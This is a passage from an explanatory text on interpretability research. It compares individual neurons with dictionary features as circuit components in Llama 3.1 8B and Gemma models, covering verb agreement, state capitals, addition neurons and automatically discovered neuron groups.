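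Dictionary features have drawbacks too. They only approximate the layer, leaving part of its activity in an error term that nobody can interpret, and a new dictionary must be trained for every model. By 2026 there was also reason to think that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons.

### Subject and verb in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dictionary features as parts of a circuit, a set of units that together produce some behaviour. In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the subject. They measured the difference between the scores the model gives to the right and wrong verb forms before it converts the scores to probabilities.

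To find the neurons responsible, they changed the number of the subject and estimated each neuron's share of the resulting change:

attribution = (a − a′) × slope

Here a is the neuron's activation in the original sentence, a′ is its activation in the changed one, and the slope is how fast the score difference rises with the activation. If a neuron has activation 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the slope is 0.5, it accounts for one point of the difference. The slope usually varies with the activation, so integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, averages it between a′ and a. A newer method, RelP, treats the model as linear around the given sentence and calculates the slope once.

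The neurons with the highest attributions form the circuit. Since attributions are only estimates, Arora and colleagues then tested the circuit in the original model:

faithfulness = (m₁ − m₀) / (m − m₀)

completeness = (m₂ − m₀) / (m − m₀)

In these formulas, m is the score difference in the intact model, and m₀ is the difference when every neuron is fixed at its average. For m₁, only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed, and for m₂, only those inside it are. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If m is 5, m₀ is 1, m₁ is 4.6 and m₂ is 1.4, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

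With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values of both measures. (A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.) Circuits made of dictionary features were no smaller, although with integrated gradients they had done slightly better than circuits made of neurons.

Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons in large part because those comparisons treated the MLP's output, the list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, as the neurons. A single active hidden unit changes nearly every number in that list, so a circuit built from those numbers has to include many of them. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units, which have a privileged basis, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

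The sentences followed four fixed templates, each with 40 pairs held out for testing, so the 200 neurons may not be enough for agreement in ordinary text. The attention steps also kept working throughout. Listing the neurons doesn't explain how they carry out the computation. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. By contrast, the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied carried grammatical number over long distances in two units.

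### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to use the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which the question doesn't mention. The researchers used attribution to identify 257 neurons for this question, then chose 23 with meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

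| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | not given |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The descriptions of single neurons often fit their group's supposed role only loosely. The researchers tested these roles by multiplying each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

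Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already found the same six categories in another model, using dictionary features. The agreement is encouraging, but anyone who searches 257 descriptions for six known themes is likely to find some matches. The other 234 neurons also remain unexplained. The intervention is better evidence, although the researchers chose a separate factor for each group.

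They tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 of their questions. The neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. In most of the questions, changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This neuron therefore strongly influences whether the answer is a capital, but other neurons must determine which capital, since the same neuron is involved in questions about many states.

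### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Several neurons can also each do part of a calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When the researchers took the activity that represents the sum in the prompt "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

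Most of the addition happens in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues first found a small set of directions in the residual stream that determine the answer, then selected the 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons whose outgoing weights point largely along those directions. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy at adding numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%, so the 28 account for most of the layer's contribution to addition.

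The activation of each of these neurons rises and falls repeatedly as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 5 responds in much the same way to the sums 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. The neurons that share a period T also share a plane in the residual stream, in which the model represents the sum n as an angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

For 18 + 4 = 22 and a period of 5, this gives 1,584°, which is four full turns plus 144°. Each neuron adds an arrow along its own line in the plane, with a length that depends on its activation. Together, the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's angle. If two neurons are equally active and their arrows point to 72° and 216°, the total points to 144°, though neither arrow does alone. An angle of 144° fits sums of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. The neurons with period 2 rule out the odd numbers, and those with longer periods narrow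 the choice further.

Some of these neurons have simple roles. One is active when an even number and an odd number are added, and another when both numbers are even. Setting these two to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse. Other neurons have more complicated roles. In one, the gate opens when the starting hour or month is a multiple of five, and the second weighted sum responds when the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neuron multiplies the two, so it is active mainly when both conditions hold.

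Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may add differently, and they did not study questions that require counting backwards, such as "four months before July". The 28 neurons are probably not the complete set. With only these neurons working, most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

### Dictionary features that copy neurons

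If small groups of neurons can carry out a computation, dictionary features may often be duplicating those neurons. This question arises mainly for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods in a model whose MLP output is, by design, the sum of contributions from a few active neurons, so the correct decomposition is known. On average, the transcoder's directions were 53% more similar to the neurons' outgoing weights than the autoencoder's were. A transcoder whose features match neurons may therefore be describing the layer correctly.

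Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a copy if its incoming and outgoing weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Unrelated lists of thousands of numbers almost always have a similarity close to 0, so values this high are very unlikely to be accidental.

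In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, with one billion weights, 5.9% of the features were copies, but they made up 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest, with 27 billion, copies were 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations. The transcoders stayed the same size while the number of neurons grew, so a larger share of the features could be copies. The rise therefore doesn't show that larger models have more readable neurons.

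Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders with different random starting weights on the same layer of a Gemma model, and checked which features appeared in both.

| Features in the transcoder | Appear in both | Copy a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

When the researchers retrained the transcoders, about nine in ten copies recurred. Among the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. These figures are evidence against treating every dictionary feature as something the model contains. They don't test the invariance claim, because the researchers used the same language model both times, with the same neurons.

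The instability may come partly from how the transcoders were trained. With one of the two training methods, many features that weren't copies of neurons had barely moved from their random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at the neurons' own directions instead, the share with incoming weights at least moderately similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on the training setup, and the features that fail to recur could include real ones that training hasn't yet found precisely.

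Dictionary features also do better than neurons in several respects:

- **Early layers:** transcoders there contain few copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic.
- **Two-word phrases:** the researchers picked the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases. The text that activated the feature most contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.
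- **Moderate activations:** neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activations, but their scores fell further when the examples came from the whole range.

A high test score can hide a problem, as the result for phrases shows. The best neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but something other than the phrase activated them most.

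Defenders of dictionary features can cite the drop at moderate activations to repeat an old objection, shared by Bricken and colleagues, to labels based on strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski reply, much as Tigges and colleagues did, that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect. For each token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in a layer, and they trained a correction to the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. But they trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, which gives the neurons an advantage over a transcoder trained only to reproduce the layer's output. Without the correction, the neurons preserved neither the predictions nor the layer's output well.

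Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where a transcoder seems to clarify what the neurons do. When a Gemma model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in one layer, and none is specific to red. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents such features or the transcoder constructs them.

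### Groups that nobody chose in advance

The circuits for verbs, capitals and sums all began with a task that a researcher had picked. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups without choosing tasks first. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts:

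1. For each prompt, estimate how much every neuron affects the model's most likely next word, and keep the five most influential neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering program to divide the linked neurons into groups. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep groups of at most 128 neurons.
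4. Test the groups on millions of new prompts.

The tests compare the model's predictions before and after an intervention by their KL divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the original probability of each possible next word, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all words. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a word, lowering that word's probability to 50% gives a D of 0.69, and lowering it to 82% gives 0.20. A group explains one or more layers on a prompt if all three of these conditions hold:

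- Fixing the group's neurons in those layers at zero gives a D of at least 0.7.
- Fixing all the MLP neurons in those layers at zero also gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prompt.
- Fixing all of them except the group at zero gives at most 0.2.

The second and third tests spare a few "always on" neurons, which are influential on more than 20% of prompts.

At least one layer passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, and on 3.3% a single group explained twelve or more layers. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough on 6.7%. Shilov and colleagues tested how often arbitrary groups would pass by swapping neurons between groups in a smaller run, keeping each group's size and layers. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, and the real ones about 10%. The real groups did clearly better than chance, but passing the tests on a single prompt is weak evidence for any one group.

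The 10.3% also doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these groups explain. The interventions affect only the last token, and all other layers, the attention steps and every neuron at earlier positions in the text keep working normally. The method can therefore miss groups that work across several positions. Shilov and colleagues add that it may also miss groups because relevant prompts were too rare or because each clustering assigns a neuron to only one group. The remaining prompts may still have groups that the method didn't find.

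A language model sorted the groups by function. The largest class, 42.3%, completes common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5% suppress a particular word, such as "fraction", that the model would otherwise predict too often. Grammar accounts for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the explained prompts, while retrieval and computation account for about 3% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad. If the labels are roughly right, most of the groups deal more with a text's wording than with its subject.

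### Six neurons after "an"

One group helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To check the reverse, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them.

Removing the six neurons gave a median D of 4.99. For example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the researchers kept only the group and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median D was 0.053.

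They then tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. Apart from these six and the always-on neurons, they switched off all MLP neurons in the six layers.

| Neurons of the group that still work | Average D |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
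| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing the neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them matters. The neuron in layer 14 does more on its own than any other, but the other five can replace it completely, even with the rest of the MLP neurons in these layers switched off.

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A simple calculation shows how it could arise even if no neuron is a copy of another. Suppose the model gives words that start with a consonant a lead of 4 points, and each working neuron in the group adds 3 points to words that start with a vowel. The probability of a vowel is then σ(3k − 4), where k is the number of working neurons and σ is the S-shaped function. This is 2% with no working neurons, 27% with one, 88% with two and 99% with three. Further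 neurons add points but hardly change the probability. The calculation is simplified, because the real neurons contribute unequally.

Other groups have less redundancy. In one group that copies a name or term from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised D from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Few units, acting together

All these groups use a small number of neurons in combination, but they don't all use the same kind of code. The addition neurons form a distributed representation as Hinton and colleagues defined it, because each sum is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron helps with many sums. They also resemble the colour-and-shape code, because each neuron has a role we can describe. We can label a neuron "even plus odd" just as we can label a unit "red", though neither is enough on its own to identify the sum or the object.

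In the "an" group, six neurons support a single distinction. This is closer to a local code with spare units, or to what van Gelder called a representation merely extended over several units. Shilov and colleagues label the group as a whole and don't say what each neuron responds to, so the individual neurons may be harder to interpret than the group. This is also true of the Dallas circuit, where the Dallas group includes a neuron described mainly in terms of Houston.

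Researchers don't yet know why a model would dedicate a few neurons to some computations. Shilov and colleagues speculate that this helps with frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as grammatical agreement or closing a bracket, because separate neurons reduce interference from other functions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, common and important features were likewise the ones that had their own units. Shilov and colleagues didn't test their idea, and they point out that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily in any case.
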